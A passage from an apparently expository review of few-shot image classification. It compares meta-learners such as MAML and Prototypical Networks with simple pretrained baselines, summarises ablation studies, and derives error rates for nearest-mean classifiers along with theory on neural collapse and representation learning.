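| Dhillon and colleagues, support set only | WRN-28-10 | 57.73 | 78.17 | 66.58 | 85.55 |
| The same, transductive | WRN-28-10 | 65.73 | 78.40 | 73.34 | 85.50 |

### What the comparisons held equal

The backbone is the most obvious confound, and it affects both sides of the argument. Published scores for Prototypical Networks on one-shot miniImageNet range from 49.42 per cent with four layers to 62.60 with WRN-28-10. Comparing a new method on a large backbone with the original scores therefore mostly measures the difference in backbone. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison with MetaOptNet. Chen and colleagues also avoided it, but their ResNets used images of 224 by 224 pixels and their four-layer network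 used 84 by 84, so their comparison of network depths also varies image resolution.

The training schedules also differed. The baselines made 400 passes over 38,400 images, or about 15 million image presentations, while the five-shot meta-learners trained on 40,000 episodes of 105 images, or about 4 million. The researchers kept the version of each meta-learner that did best on the validation classes. For three of the four on miniImageNet with the small network, that version came after 35,300 to 37,100 episodes, close to the end, so those three might have improved with more training. The researchers also trained Prototypical Networks on 5-way episodes for consistency, which lowered their one-shot accuracy by three points compared with the 30-way training that Snell and colleagues recommended.

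Tuning effort is harder to equalize, because a method's inventors usually know best how to tune it. MAML is sensitive to its settings. *How to train your MAML* (2018) introduced a version with learned step sizes for each inner step, among other changes, and reported better results on Omniglot and miniImageNet, but Chen and colleagues used plain first-order MAML. Baselines also depend on tuning. *LibFewShot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) re-implemented 18 methods in one codebase and closely reproduced the ResNet-12 result of Tian and colleagues, with 62.80 per cent on one-shot miniImageNet tasks. With a four-layer network and common settings for all methods, the same recipe got 47.97, behind MAML at 49.55. Tian and colleagues had reported 55.25 for a network of that size, which would put the baseline ahead of MAML, after training it for 240 passes, more than twice as long as their ResNet-12,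 and taking the embedding from a different layer.

Some meta-learners also scored lower under equal treatment. The literature often cites LEO at 61.76 per cent, but it reached 55.89 when Li and colleagues ran it in its original configuration. According to Dhillon and colleagues, LEO's developers had tuned it separately for each kind of task, changing some settings by up to six orders of magnitude. Dhillon and colleagues used the same settings for all their benchmarks.

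### Whether a good embedding is all you need

These studies show that on miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, a network trained by ordinary classification does about as well as one trained on episodes, given a modern backbone and a sensible classifier. The results don't support several stronger claims about simple baselines.

Few-shot accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the embedding. Tian and colleagues compared classifiers on one frozen ResNet-12 and found that five-shot accuracy on miniImageNet was 69.96 per cent with nearest neighbours and 79.27 per cent with logistic regression on rescaled embeddings. This nine-point gap is larger than most gaps between published meta-learners, and it comes entirely from how the classifier uses the 25 labelled images.

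As Tian and colleagues note, these results do not count against meta-learning in general, and MAML may still be the better choice in fields such as reinforcement learning. They attribute the baseline's success to the fact that the classes in the benchmarks' training tasks never overlap or conflict, so all the tasks fit into a single large classification problem. When they gave each training task its own output layer, so that the network never had to distinguish between classes from different tasks, the one-shot score fell from 62.02 to 58.53. Many families of tasks cannot be merged in this way. For instance, the sine waves of Finn and colleagues require different outputs for the same input.

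Training on episodes can also improve a good embedding. In *Meta-Baseline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) started with an ordinary classifier that compared queries with class averages by cosine similarity, then trained the same ResNet-12 further on episodes using that comparison. On miniImageNet, this raised one-shot accuracy from 58.91 to 63.17 per cent and five-shot accuracy from 77.76 to 79.26 per cent. On tieredImageNet, one-shot accuracy rose by half a point and five-shot accuracy did not improve. Li and colleagues likewise concluded from their 18 methods that episodes help most after ordinary pretraining.

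Chen, Liu and colleagues traced the difference between the two datasets to how similar the test classes are to the training classes. When they shuffled the classes of tieredImageNet at random, removing its separation by category, the one-shot gain from episodic training grew from 0.76 to 2.81 points. In a smaller version with 64 training classes, it grew from 1.53 to 4.24. They also found that further episodic training could improve accuracy on new images of the base classes while accuracy on novel classes declined. Training on episodes from the start, without the classification stage, gave slightly higher accuracy on base classes (86.74 per cent against 86.42) and much lower accuracy on novel classes (58.54 against 63.33). In their experiments, episodes taught the network to solve small tasks built from familiar classes, while ordinary classification gave it features that carried over to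 unfamiliar ones. The principle of Vinyals and colleagues that training should match testing applies to the format of the task but not to the classes, which always differ.

The most controlled comparison of the two approaches found no general winner. Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, gave ordinary pretraining and MAML the same architecture and optimiser, trained both until they stopped improving, and tested them on 21 few-shot benchmarks. On average, pretraining won on benchmarks with similar tasks and MAML won on those with more diverse tasks, but both differences were about 0.1 standard deviations of accuracy across test tasks, which is conventionally considered small. One standard deviation was typically about 17 percentage points, so 0.1 is still nearly two points, as much as many papers in this field have reported as progress. Large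 differences on individual benchmarks also cancelled out in these averages. Pretraining won by more than one standard deviation on flowers and textures, and full MAML won by as much on birds. On miniImageNet, pretraining beat full MAML when MAML took five adaptation steps at test time, but lost when MAML took ten.

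## Taking meta-learners apart to see which part does the work

Simple baselines often match meta-learners, but the scores alone don't show why. Researchers investigate this with ablations, in which they remove one part of a method, keep the rest the same, and measure how much accuracy falls. The two obvious parts to remove from a meta-learner are its adaptation to the support set at test time and its episodes during training.

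### MAML without most of its adaptation

MAML adapts all of a network's weights to each new task with a few gradient steps. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) studied what those steps accomplish. The steps might substantially change the features that the network computes, which the researchers call rapid learning. Or the starting weights might already compute features that suit new tasks, so that the steps change very little, which they call feature reuse.

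The question concerns only the body of the network, or every layer except the last. The last layer, or head, turns the embedding into five class scores. It has to change for each task because the class numbers are arbitrary.

Raghu and colleagues trained a four-layer network on miniImageNet with ordinary MAML. At test time they froze the first layer during the gradient steps, then the first two, and so on. With only the final classifier left to adapt, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 46.3 per cent on one-shot tasks and from 63.1 to 61.0 on five-shot tasks. The one-shot drop is about the size of the variation between training runs. The five-shot drop is larger, perhaps because adaptation uses 25 labelled images instead of five.

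They also used canonical correlation analysis to compare each layer's output before and after adaptation. This method finds the weighted combinations of units in one layer that correlate most strongly with combinations of units in another. It gives 0 for unrelated layers and 1 for equivalent ones. Every layer of the body scored above 0.9, and the head scored below 0.5. The pattern was the same a third of the way through training.

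Raghu and colleagues then built two reduced versions of MAML. ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop) adapts only the head, both in training and at test time. NIL (No Inner Loop) takes a network trained with ANIL and makes no gradient steps on the new task. It discards the head at test time and labels each query by its cosine similarity to the embedded support images, as Matching Networks do. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

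| What adapts to a new task | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network (MAML) | 93.7 | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| The head only, at test time | – | 46.3 | 61.0 |
| The head only, in training and at test time (ANIL) | 96.2 | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| Nothing (NIL) | 96.7 | 48.0 | 62.2 |

On these benchmarks, a network that only stores the embeddings of the support images does about as well as one that is retrained on those images. ANIL also did at least as well as MAML on simulated robots. In a task that required running in a given direction, its average reward was 363, compared with 170 for MAML. The robot tasks share one robot and differ mainly in the goal, so it is not surprising that one set of features works for all of them.

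NIL does not adapt at test time, but its network still comes from two-loop training. To see what that training contributes, Raghu and colleagues trained the same network in other ways and tested each version with the NIL procedure. On one-shot miniImageNet tasks, MAML training gave 48.4 per cent accuracy, ordinary classification 39.7, and random weights 32.9. Chance is 20 per cent. They concluded that training with a head that adapts to each task produces better features. Their ordinary classifier was probably weak, though, since Wang and colleagues reached 48.08 per cent with rescaled embeddings from a four-layer network.

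### Adapting the body instead of the head

MAML could also be reusing features because adapting the head is easier. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) tested the opposite of ANIL in *BOIL* (Body Only update in Inner Loop), which freezes the head and adapts only the body. The gradient steps therefore have to move each class's embeddings to where the fixed head classifies them correctly. The table gives their 5-way 5-shot accuracies in per cent with a four-layer network. "Cars" is a set of photographs of car models.

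| Trained on | Tested on | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 61.75 | 63.04 | 66.45 |
| Cars | Cars | 53.23 | 61.95 | 75.18 |
| miniImageNet | Birds | 53.09 | 55.82 | 60.92 |
| Cars | miniImageNet | 30.64 | 35.38 | 44.51 |

BOIL's features changed during adaptation. When Oh and colleagues removed the head and assigned queries to the nearest class average, BOIL's accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 32.03 per cent before adaptation to 64.61 per cent after it, while MAML's went from 64.61 to 64.47 per cent. Most of the change in BOIL's features happened in the last of the four convolutional layers.

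So a meta-learner can learn a lot from the support set if its design forces it to. The evidence that this works better than reusing features is weaker than the table suggests. In the test without a head, ANIL's unadapted features scored 66.11 per cent on miniImageNet, almost the same as the full BOIL method. When trained on miniImageNet and tested on Cars, they scored 49.62 per cent, against 50.64 for full BOIL and 46.55 for ANIL with its head. Much of ANIL's deficit on these tasks therefore came from its head, not its features. Oh and colleagues also say that their settings suited BOIL better than its rivals, although BOIL still won when each method had its own best settings. BOIL's gains are much larger after training on Cars, where the narrow training set may well leave features that need to change.

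### Pairs that episodes throw away

Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks don't adapt any weights at test time, so the part to remove in an ablation is episodic training. Laenen and Bertinetto (2020) removed it in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*.

These methods learn from distances between labelled images, but an episode uses only the distances between a query image and a support image, and ignores those between two queries or two support images. With $w$ classes, $n$ support images and $m$ query images per class, the counts are

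$$\text{pairs used}=w^2mn,\qquad \text{pairs available}=\frac{w(m+n)\,\big(w(m+n)-1\big)}{2}.$$

Snell and colleagues trained their five-shot model on episodes of 20 classes, with 5 support and 15 query images per class. Each episode has 400 images, which form 79,800 pairs, but training uses only the 30,000 that pair a support image with a query image. Their one-shot episodes, with 30 classes and one support image per class, use 13,500 of 114,960 pairs, or 12 per cent. Using the other pairs would take little extra computation because the network has already computed every embedding.

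To use them all, Laenen and Bertinetto turned to Neighbourhood Component Analysis (NCA), a method that predates deep few-shot learning. It has no support or query set. For a batch $B$ of images with embeddings $z_i$ and labels $y_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert^2}}.$$

Each image in the batch serves in turn as the query, with all the others as its support set. The fraction is the share of the query's total similarity to the support set that comes from images of the query's class.

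With a ResNet-12 on one-shot miniImageNet tasks, Prototypical Networks scored 59.78 per cent with Snell and colleagues' episode sizes and 61.32 with the best sizes Laenen and Bertinetto found, while NCA scored 62.55. On tieredImageNet, the three scores were 65.80, 66.89 and 68.35. Tuning the episode sizes closed much of the gap to NCA, which avoids that tuning because it has only a batch size to set.

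Further ablations traced the remaining gap mostly to the division into support and query sets. Neither computing prototypes during training nor sampling images repeatedly across episodes hurt performance. When Laenen and Bertinetto trained NCA on a random fraction of the pairs in each batch, it scored about the same as Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks did with an equal fraction. If training in the same format as the test had special value, as Vinyals and colleagues' matching principle implies, the episodic methods should have beaten NCA with randomly discarded pairs.

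The result applies to methods that compare embeddings and fit nothing to the support set. MAML has another reason to use separate query images, because a loss on the images its inner step has just fitted would partly reward memorization. Laenen and Bertinetto do, though, cite work by Bai and colleagues that found the support-query split inefficient for methods that fit a classifier in the inner loop.

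### Getting better at the wrong classes

In the *Meta-Baseline* experiments, episodic training could raise accuracy on new images of the base classes while lowering it on novel classes. This suggests that episodes have a drawback that using more pairs would not obviously remove. Ordinary overfitting can't explain the result, because an overfitted network also does badly on new images of familiar classes. Chen, Liu and colleagues call the effect class-level overfitting and attribute it to a mismatch between the training objective, which covers only the base classes, and the test on novel classes.

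More data didn't remove the mismatch. The researchers split the full ImageNet collection at random into 800 base and 200 novel classes and saw the same decline during episodic training. Stopping at the right point still raised a 50-layer network's one-shot accuracy from 86.07 to 89.70 per cent. Five-shot accuracy stayed at 96.14 per cent, probably because the network did best on the validation classes before any episodes. One example per class gives a poor estimate of the class average, which leaves more for episodic training to correct, while the plain average of five examples is already good.

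The size of the gain also depended on the distance used. Starting from the same classifier on miniImageNet, episodic training with cosine similarity raised one-shot accuracy from 60.58 to 63.33 per cent. With Euclidean distance, accuracy rose from 56.29 to 60.19 per cent, still below the cosine version's starting accuracy. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that a distance that already works well requires fewer changes to the embedding, and so preserves more of its transferability.

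The mismatch is clearest in their tests on Meta-Dataset, where they trained on eight of its ten collections. Episodic training after classification raised accuracy on Omniglot from 76.9 to 89.4 per cent, on aircraft from 69.8 to 81.7, and on sketches from 62.7 to 74.5. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 55.0 to 48.0. On the two collections with no training images, traffic signs and the everyday scenes of MSCOCO, it lowered accuracy by 9.8 and 9.5 points. Average accuracy over all ten collections was 68.25 per cent with or without episodic training.

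### Defences of meta-learned features

Goldblum, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Unraveling Meta-Learning*, argue that some meta-learners produce better features than ordinary training. To check whether the advantage was limited to the classifier used in meta-training, they tested MetaOptNet's ResNet-12 and the same network trained by ordinary classification with four ways of adapting to the support set: a support vector machine, ridge regression, nearest class average and MAML's gradient steps. On one-shot miniImageNet tasks, the meta-learned backbone was more accurate with all four, by 5 to 10 points. On five-shot tasks, it was more accurate with three of the four, by 2 to 3 points.

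Their explanation is that meta-learning packs the embeddings of each class more tightly. They measured the spread of embeddings around their class average, divided by the spread of the class averages around the overall average. When this ratio is low, the choice of labelled image for a class matters little. On miniImageNet, the ratio was 1.29 for the meta-learned network and 3.13 for the ordinary one.

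If tight classes explain the advantage, encouraging them directly should improve ordinary training. Goldblum and colleagues added the ratio to the ordinary loss as a penalty. One-shot accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 56.18 to 59.38 per cent, about halfway to MetaOptNet's 62.64. On CIFAR-FS the penalized classifier reached 72.3, about the same as MetaOptNet's 72.0. Training on miniImageNet took 7.4 hours, compared with 88 for MetaOptNet. These results support their account of what the features have in common, but also show that ordinary training can gain much of the advantage without episodes.

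The ordinary network in these tests was also noticeably weaker than the best available, since Tian and colleagues nearly matched MetaOptNet on one-shot tasks with a ResNet-12 of the same design.

Tighter classes cannot explain MAML's results either. Goldblum and colleagues found that MAML's features were more spread out than those of an ordinary network, with ratios of 3.94 after one-shot training and 3.70 after five-shot training, compared with 3.35 for the ordinary network. They suggest that methods that fine-tune the whole network work instead because their starting weights lie close to good weights for many tasks. They tested this on Reptile, a simplified relative of MAML that moves the starting weights towards the weights it reaches on each task. Adding a penalty that kept the weights for different tasks close together raised Reptile's one-shot accuracy from 49.97 to 51.94 per cent.

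### What one benchmark can settle

An ablation on miniImageNet can show only that a part is unnecessary for similar tasks, with the network and settings tested. The benchmark's test classes come from the same collection as its training classes, so a network body trained on one set needs little change for the other. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from such benchmarks and suggest repeating the work on Meta-Dataset.

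The settings of the remaining parts matter too. Oh and colleagues varied the head's inner-loop learning rate while keeping the body's at 0.5. Five-shot accuracy on miniImageNet was 66.45 per cent with the head frozen, 38.81 with a head rate of 0.05, and 61.75 with a head rate of 0.5. Freezing the head worked best, but comparing only the two nonzero rates would suggest that adapting it is essential.

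Miranda and colleagues linked the contest between pretraining and MAML to the diversity of a benchmark's tasks. To measure diversity, they passed each task through a fixed network pretrained on ImageNet, refitted its last layer, and recorded how sensitive the predictions were to each weight. The resulting list of numbers $f$ serves as a fingerprint of the task. The diversity of a benchmark is the average cosine distance between the fingerprints of two of its tasks,

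$$\mathrm{div}(B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[1-\cos(f_{\tau_1},f_{\tau_2})\big].$$

miniImageNet scored 0.119, Omniglot 0.167 and Meta-Dataset 0.173. Miranda and colleagues drew the line between low and high diversity at 0.146, roughly the average, and counted a win wherever the gap exceeded about one percentage point. Below the line, pretraining won 20 comparisons and MAML 19, with one tie. Above it, MAML won 18 and pretraining 6, with 18 ties.

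MAML won more often than pretraining on diverse benchmarks, but diversity does not predict the results within the low-diversity group. MAML won on the three least diverse benchmarks, CIFAR-FS, FC100 (another subset of CIFAR-100) and aircraft, which had diversity scores between 0.106 and 0.110. Pretraining won by the widest margins on textures, abstract paintings and flowers, which scored between 0.128 and 0.138. If low diversity favoured pretraining, pretraining should have done best on the three least diverse benchmarks.

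*Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (2025), a follow-up on twelve datasets, reports that test accuracy rises with dataset diversity for both MAML variants and ordinary supervised training, and that diversity accounts for 15 to 42 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Datasets also differ in difficulty, and Omniglot is both one of the easiest and one of the more diverse by this measure, so the correlation alone doesn't show that diverse training data cause better few-shot learning.

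## Why a good embedding makes a few examples enough

The baselines and the ablations both suggest that most of a few-shot score comes from the embedding. Calculating the error of the nearest-average rule that Prototypical Networks use shows how this can happen, because it separates the contribution of the labelled examples from that of the previously trained backbone.

### The error of a nearest-mean classifier

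Suppose a backbone turns each image into an embedding of $d$ numbers. The embeddings of two new classes, A and B, have means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ a distance $D$ apart. Embeddings of either class scatter around their mean with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation $s$ in each of the $d$ dimensions. The learner gets $k$ labelled images of each class, averages their embeddings, and assigns a query image to the class with the nearer average.

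Take a query from class A, $x=\mu_A+z$, where $z$ is noise. The learner's averages miss the true means by errors $e_A$ and $e_B$. Averaging $k$ images reduces the noise, so these errors have a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{k}$ in each dimension. The classifier is right when the query is nearer to A's average than to B's, which means that

$$h=\tfrac12\lVert x-(\mu_B+e_B)\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert x-(\mu_A+e_A)\rVert^2$$

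is positive. Write $\Delta=\mu_A-\mu_B$, a vector of length $D$. Expanding the squares gives

$$h=\frac{D^2}{2}+\Delta\cdot z-\Delta\cdot e_B+z\cdot(e_A-e_B)+\tfrac12\big(\lVert e_B\rVert^2-\lVert e_A\rVert^2\big).$$

Everything after $D^2/2$ averages to zero, so the mean of $h$ is $D^2/2$. The random terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up.

| Random term | Where it comes from | Variance |
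|---|---|---|
| $\Delta\cdot z$ | the query's own deviation along the line between the classes | $D^2s^2$ |
| $\Delta\cdot e_B$ | the error in B's average along that line | $D^2s^2/k$ |
| $z\cdot(e_A-e_B)$ | chance alignment between the query's noise and the errors in the averages | $2ds^4/k$ |
| $\tfrac12(\lVert e_B\rVert^2-\lVert e_A\rVert^2)$ | one average happening to lie further from its true mean than the other | $ds^4/k^2$ |

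Dividing the mean by the square root of the total variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio. With $r=D/s$, the distance between the classes in units of the noise, it is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{r^2/2}{\sqrt{r^2\left(1+\frac1k\right)+\frac{2d}{k}+\frac{d}{k^2}}}.$$

When $d$ is large, $h$ is nearly normal because it is a sum of many small random contributions. The error rate is then about the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the SNR.

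For $r=4$, $d=50$ and one example per class, the numerator is 8 and the variance under the root is $32+100+50=182$. The SNR is 0.59 and the error is 28 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Most of the variance comes from the terms that contain $d$. A single image typically lies about $\sqrt{50}\,s\approx7s$ from its class mean, while the two means are only $4s$ apart, so one image is a poor guide to where its class is. The same calculation gives these error rates, in per cent:

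| Embedding | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r=4$, $d=50$ | 28 | 11 | 2 |
| $r=4$, $d=500$ | 42 | 30 | 2 |
| $r=8$, $d=50$ | 3 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

The backbone fixes $r$ and $d$ before the task begins, and the learner's examples affect the error only through $k$. A backbone can raise $r$ by moving the class means apart or by shrinking the spread within each class, as Baseline++ is designed to do. Doubling $r$ cuts the one-shot error from 28 per cent to 3 per cent, which is lower than the error with the original embedding and five examples per class.

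A backbone should also confine the spread to few dimensions, because each additional noisy dimension adds variance without increasing the distance between the classes. With $d=500$, the learner needs about 41 examples per class to reach the 11 per cent error that five examples give with $d=50$. Before deep few-shot learning, Fan and Fan proved in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* that errors in estimating class centres can accumulate over many uninformative features until a classifier does no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable.

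The embedding's dimension matters less as the number of shots per class, $k$, grows, which may be why the number used in training affects the embedding. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (2019), Prototypical Networks trained with more shots per class produce embeddings that spread over more dimensions. This fits Snell and colleagues' advice to use the same number of shots in training and testing.

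### The geometry of real classes

Real classes are not round clouds of equal size. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived a formula for classes shaped like stretched ellipsoids, which may differ in size and direction. For queries from class $a$, tested against class $b$ with $k$ examples of each, its main terms are

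$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac{\tfrac12\left(\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\frac1k\left(\frac{R_b^2}{R_a^2}-1\right)\right)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k\,d_a}+\frac{\lVert\delta\cdot U_b\rVert^2}{k}+\lVert\delta\cdot U_a\rVert^2}}.$$

Here $R_a$ and $R_b$ measure the overall spread of each class, and $\delta$ is the vector between the class centres, divided by $R_a$. The matrices $U_a$ and $U_b$ hold the directions in which each class varies, weighted by how much it varies there. The effective dimension $d_a$ counts those directions for class $a$. It is 50 for a class that varies equally in 50 directions, and close to 1 if one direction dominates.

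The term with $R_b^2/R_a^2$, which the calculation above lacked, makes errors uneven when one class is more spread out than the other. A single image of the more spread-out class probably lies far from the class's centre, so queries from that class often fall nearer to the example of the compact class. In one of the researchers' one-shot tests, which asked the classifier to tell two flowers apart, it recognized 87 per cent of prairie gentians but only 44 per cent of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

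A larger $d_a$ also raises the SNR in the formula, which seems to reverse the advice about dimensions. The results differ because Sorscher and colleagues hold the total spread of a class fixed, whereas the noise per dimension is fixed in the calculation above. Extra dimensions help if they spread the same variance more thinly, but they hurt if they add variance. In the example with $r=4$ and $d=50$, spreading the same total variance over 500 dimensions reduces the noise in each by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, which raises $r$ to 12.6 and lowers the one-shot error from 28 per cent to 3.

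Few-shot learning also differs here from telling many known classes apart. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) explain in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that a network can separate more known classes at once when each class varies in few dimensions.

The two formulas differ even for round classes of equal size, because the published one leaves out some smaller terms. *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a course project by Kishida that reworks the derivation, lists them all. One of them measures how much the two classes vary in the same directions. It is small when those directions are unrelated, but in the example with $r=4$, $d=50$ and one shot, where the directions are identical, the published formula gives an error of 19 per cent instead of 28.

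Sorscher and colleagues tested their formula on a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. They chose 1,000 other classes from a larger version of ImageNet and used the nearest-mean rule to tell apart every pair. Average accuracy was 92.0 per cent with one example of each class and 98.6 per cent with five. These are two-way tasks, so the scores are not comparable with five-way scores on miniImageNet. The same network before any training averaged 56 per cent with five examples. When the researchers put the measured geometry of each class into the formula, its predictions closely matched the error on individual pairs. Images within a class varied along about 35 effective dimensions, although the embedding had 2,048.

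They then applied the same rule to recordings from 168 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a brain area that responds to whole objects. The monkeys had looked at images of 64 synthetic objects. With five examples, the rule reached 84 per cent accuracy on the recordings and 93 per cent on the ResNet-50's embeddings of the same images, and the formula again predicted the errors. The monkeys did not have to learn the new categories, so the test measures how well their neurons' activity separates objects, not how animals learn.

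St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied the theory to human brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*. Differences in accuracy between regions of visual cortex came from the distance between class centres, while differences across most layers of artificial networks came from the effective dimension.

Sorscher and colleagues also tested how well new classes could be recognised without any example images. They took numerical representations of words from a separate model trained on text, then rotated, shifted and scaled them to align with the ResNet-50's image embeddings. They fitted this alignment on the 1,000 familiar classes only. For each new class, they used the aligned position of its name in place of an average of example images. Accuracy on pairs of new classes was 93.4 per cent, slightly higher than with one photograph of each, though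 two or more photographs could beat the name. The embedding therefore already had a suitable position for animals such as the numbat, and one photograph was about as good as the name for finding it.

The formula can explain a few-shot score, but it cannot predict one for a class known only from five photographs, because measuring the class's centre, spread and directions takes many images.

### Why ordinary training clusters new classes

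The calculation explains why a clustered embedding is enough, but not why training on 64 base classes should cluster images of 20 others. The leading explanation starts from neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho observed in 2020. If training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, its embeddings of each class contract towards a single point, and these points move as far apart as possible.

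Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that the clustering carries over to new classes. They measure it by the ratio

$$V=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_A+\mathrm{Var}_B}{2D^2},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_A$ and $\mathrm{Var}_B$ are the total variances of the two classes, added over all dimensions. In the calculation above, $V=d/r^2$. Their argument has three steps.

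1. If $V$ is small on the training images, it is also small on new images of the same classes, given enough training images per class.
2. If it is small on the base classes, it is also small on average for new classes. The gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of base classes.
3. If $V$ is small for the new classes, a nearest-mean classifier makes few errors. With $N$ classes and $k$ examples of each, the error is at most $16(N-1)V(1+1/k)$.

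Step 2 treats whole classes as data points. It assumes that base and novel classes are random draws from the same collection of classes, and that the backbone keeps any two class means at least a minimum distance apart. A random split such as miniImageNet's meets the first assumption, but a split by category such as tieredImageNet's does not. This seems to matter, since the ordinary classifier in Vinyals and colleagues' experiments did much worse on held-out dog breeds than on randomly held-out classes, although dog breeds are also harder to tell apart.

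The bound in step 3 is too loose to predict scores. For a two-class, one-shot task, it guarantees better accuracy than guessing only if $V$ is below 1/64. The example with 28 per cent error has a $V$ of about 3. Galanti and colleagues also derive much tighter bounds for normally distributed classes.

The trend in their experiments supports the argument. They trained networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen classes and tracked $V$ during training. With more base classes, the new classes clustered more tightly and five-shot accuracy rose, although the base classes themselves clustered less tightly because the training task was harder. But clusters of new classes stayed much looser than those of base classes, except on the handwritten characters of EMNIST.

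### Collapse that erases the new task

Tight clusters can also destroy information that a later task needs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives the example of a network trained to sort ten kinds of image into two groups, animals and objects. If the network collapsed each group to a single point, no classifier on its embeddings could score more than 20 per cent on the original ten classes, because all five classes in a group would have the same embedding.

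They tested a milder version of this. They trained one network to tell odd digits from even ones and another to tell four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle. Then they fine-tuned versions saved at different points in training to recognize the individual digits or kinds. The more the embeddings of the training images had collapsed, the worse the fine-tuned network did. These downstream tasks had 500 and 10,000 training images, so this was not few-shot learning. A classifier with five images and a frozen backbone would have even less chance to recover lost detail. In the calculation's terms, training had reduced both the spread $s$ within each group and the distance $D$ between the kinds inside it.

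Hui and colleagues also dispute that collapse generalizes at all. On five image datasets and several architectures, the spread of test images never became negligible, even where the spread of training images did. This is a stronger objection to the term "collapse" than to the account of few-shot learning, which requires only that new images cluster tightly enough, without having to merge into points.

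Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, give a version of the theory that requires less clustering. With unlimited examples, only the query's deviation along the line between the two class means matters. Spread in all other directions affects only the error in estimating the means. They therefore measure the variance along that line alone, divided by $D^2$, and prove that the two-class error of the nearest-mean rule is at most about four times this quantity, plus corrections that depend on the total spread and shrink as examples accumulate.

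In the running example with $r=4$, the directional ratio is 1/16, so the bound on the error with unlimited examples is four times that, or 25 per cent. The actual error is 2 per cent. The bound is looser because it has to hold for noise of any shape, and the factor of four cannot be lowered without assumptions about that shape. The theorem also applies only with at least ten examples per class, so it doesn't cover the standard one-shot and five-shot tests.

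The theory suits self-supervised training, in which no labels push images of one class together. During training with four self-supervised methods on miniImageNet, the variance along the line between class means fell from 0.5–2 times $D^2$ to roughly 0.03–0.12 times $D^2$, while the total variance declined only modestly. This may be why unlabelled training did about as well as labelled training when Tian and colleagues compared the two on one network.

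It also suggests how a backbone can avoid the problem with animals and objects. An embedding that keeps variation in many directions can use one direction to separate shapes and another to separate colours. Luthra and colleagues prove that if two tasks are independent and each has little variance along the direction that separates its classes, those two directions must be nearly at right angles. They also observed this on synthetic images.

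Their comparison of the bound with actual few-shot error is weaker evidence about new classes. They tested publicly available encoders on miniImageNet, which is a subset of ImageNet. Several of these encoders had trained on ImageNet without labels, so those had probably already processed images of the test classes.

### Learning a representation from many tasks

Other theoretical work studies how much data a learner needs to find a good representation. In the simplest case, which is linear, a hidden representation reduces each input's $p$ numbers to $d$ features, with $d$ much smaller than $p$. Each task has its own weights and is to predict a number from a weighted sum of the features. The learner first fits the representation on $T$ source tasks with $n_1$ examples each, then freezes it and fits new weights on $n_2$ examples of the target task.

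Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, bound the error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{p\,d}{c\,n_1T}+\frac{d}{n_2}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels and $c$ measures how well the source inputs cover the target inputs. Without source tasks, the error would be about $\sigma^2p/n_2$. A miniImageNet photograph has 21,168 numbers, so with a 50-feature representation the examples needed for the target task would scale with 50 instead of 21,168. The price appears in the other term, which is small only if the source tasks together supply many more than $p\,d$ examples.

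In earlier work, Maurer and colleagues (2016) assumed only that source and target tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the error from the representation falls with the number of source tasks but not with the number of examples in each, and no method can avoid this in the worst case. For few-shot image classification, this means more photographs of the same base classes would not reduce this error. Du and colleagues avoided this limit by replacing the random-draw assumption with stronger ones.

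All tasks, including the new one, must share a representation, and that representation must be among those the learner searches. Nobody can check these conditions in advance for a real backbone.

The source tasks must also be diverse, meaning that their weights cover all $d$ features about equally. If every source task depends only on shape, training may discard colour, and if it does, no number of examples will help a frozen backbone with a task about colour. The linear theorem also requires at least twice as many source tasks as features. If each of miniImageNet's 64 base classes counts as a task, that allows at most 32 features, far fewer than the 1,600 in a four-layer network's embedding.

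The source inputs must vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. The error bound grows as $1/c$, where a smaller $c$ means poorer coverage of those directions. For nonlinear representations, Du and colleagues assume that all tasks have exactly the same input distribution. Few-shot benchmarks violate this assumption by design, because photographs of novel classes and base classes have different distributions.

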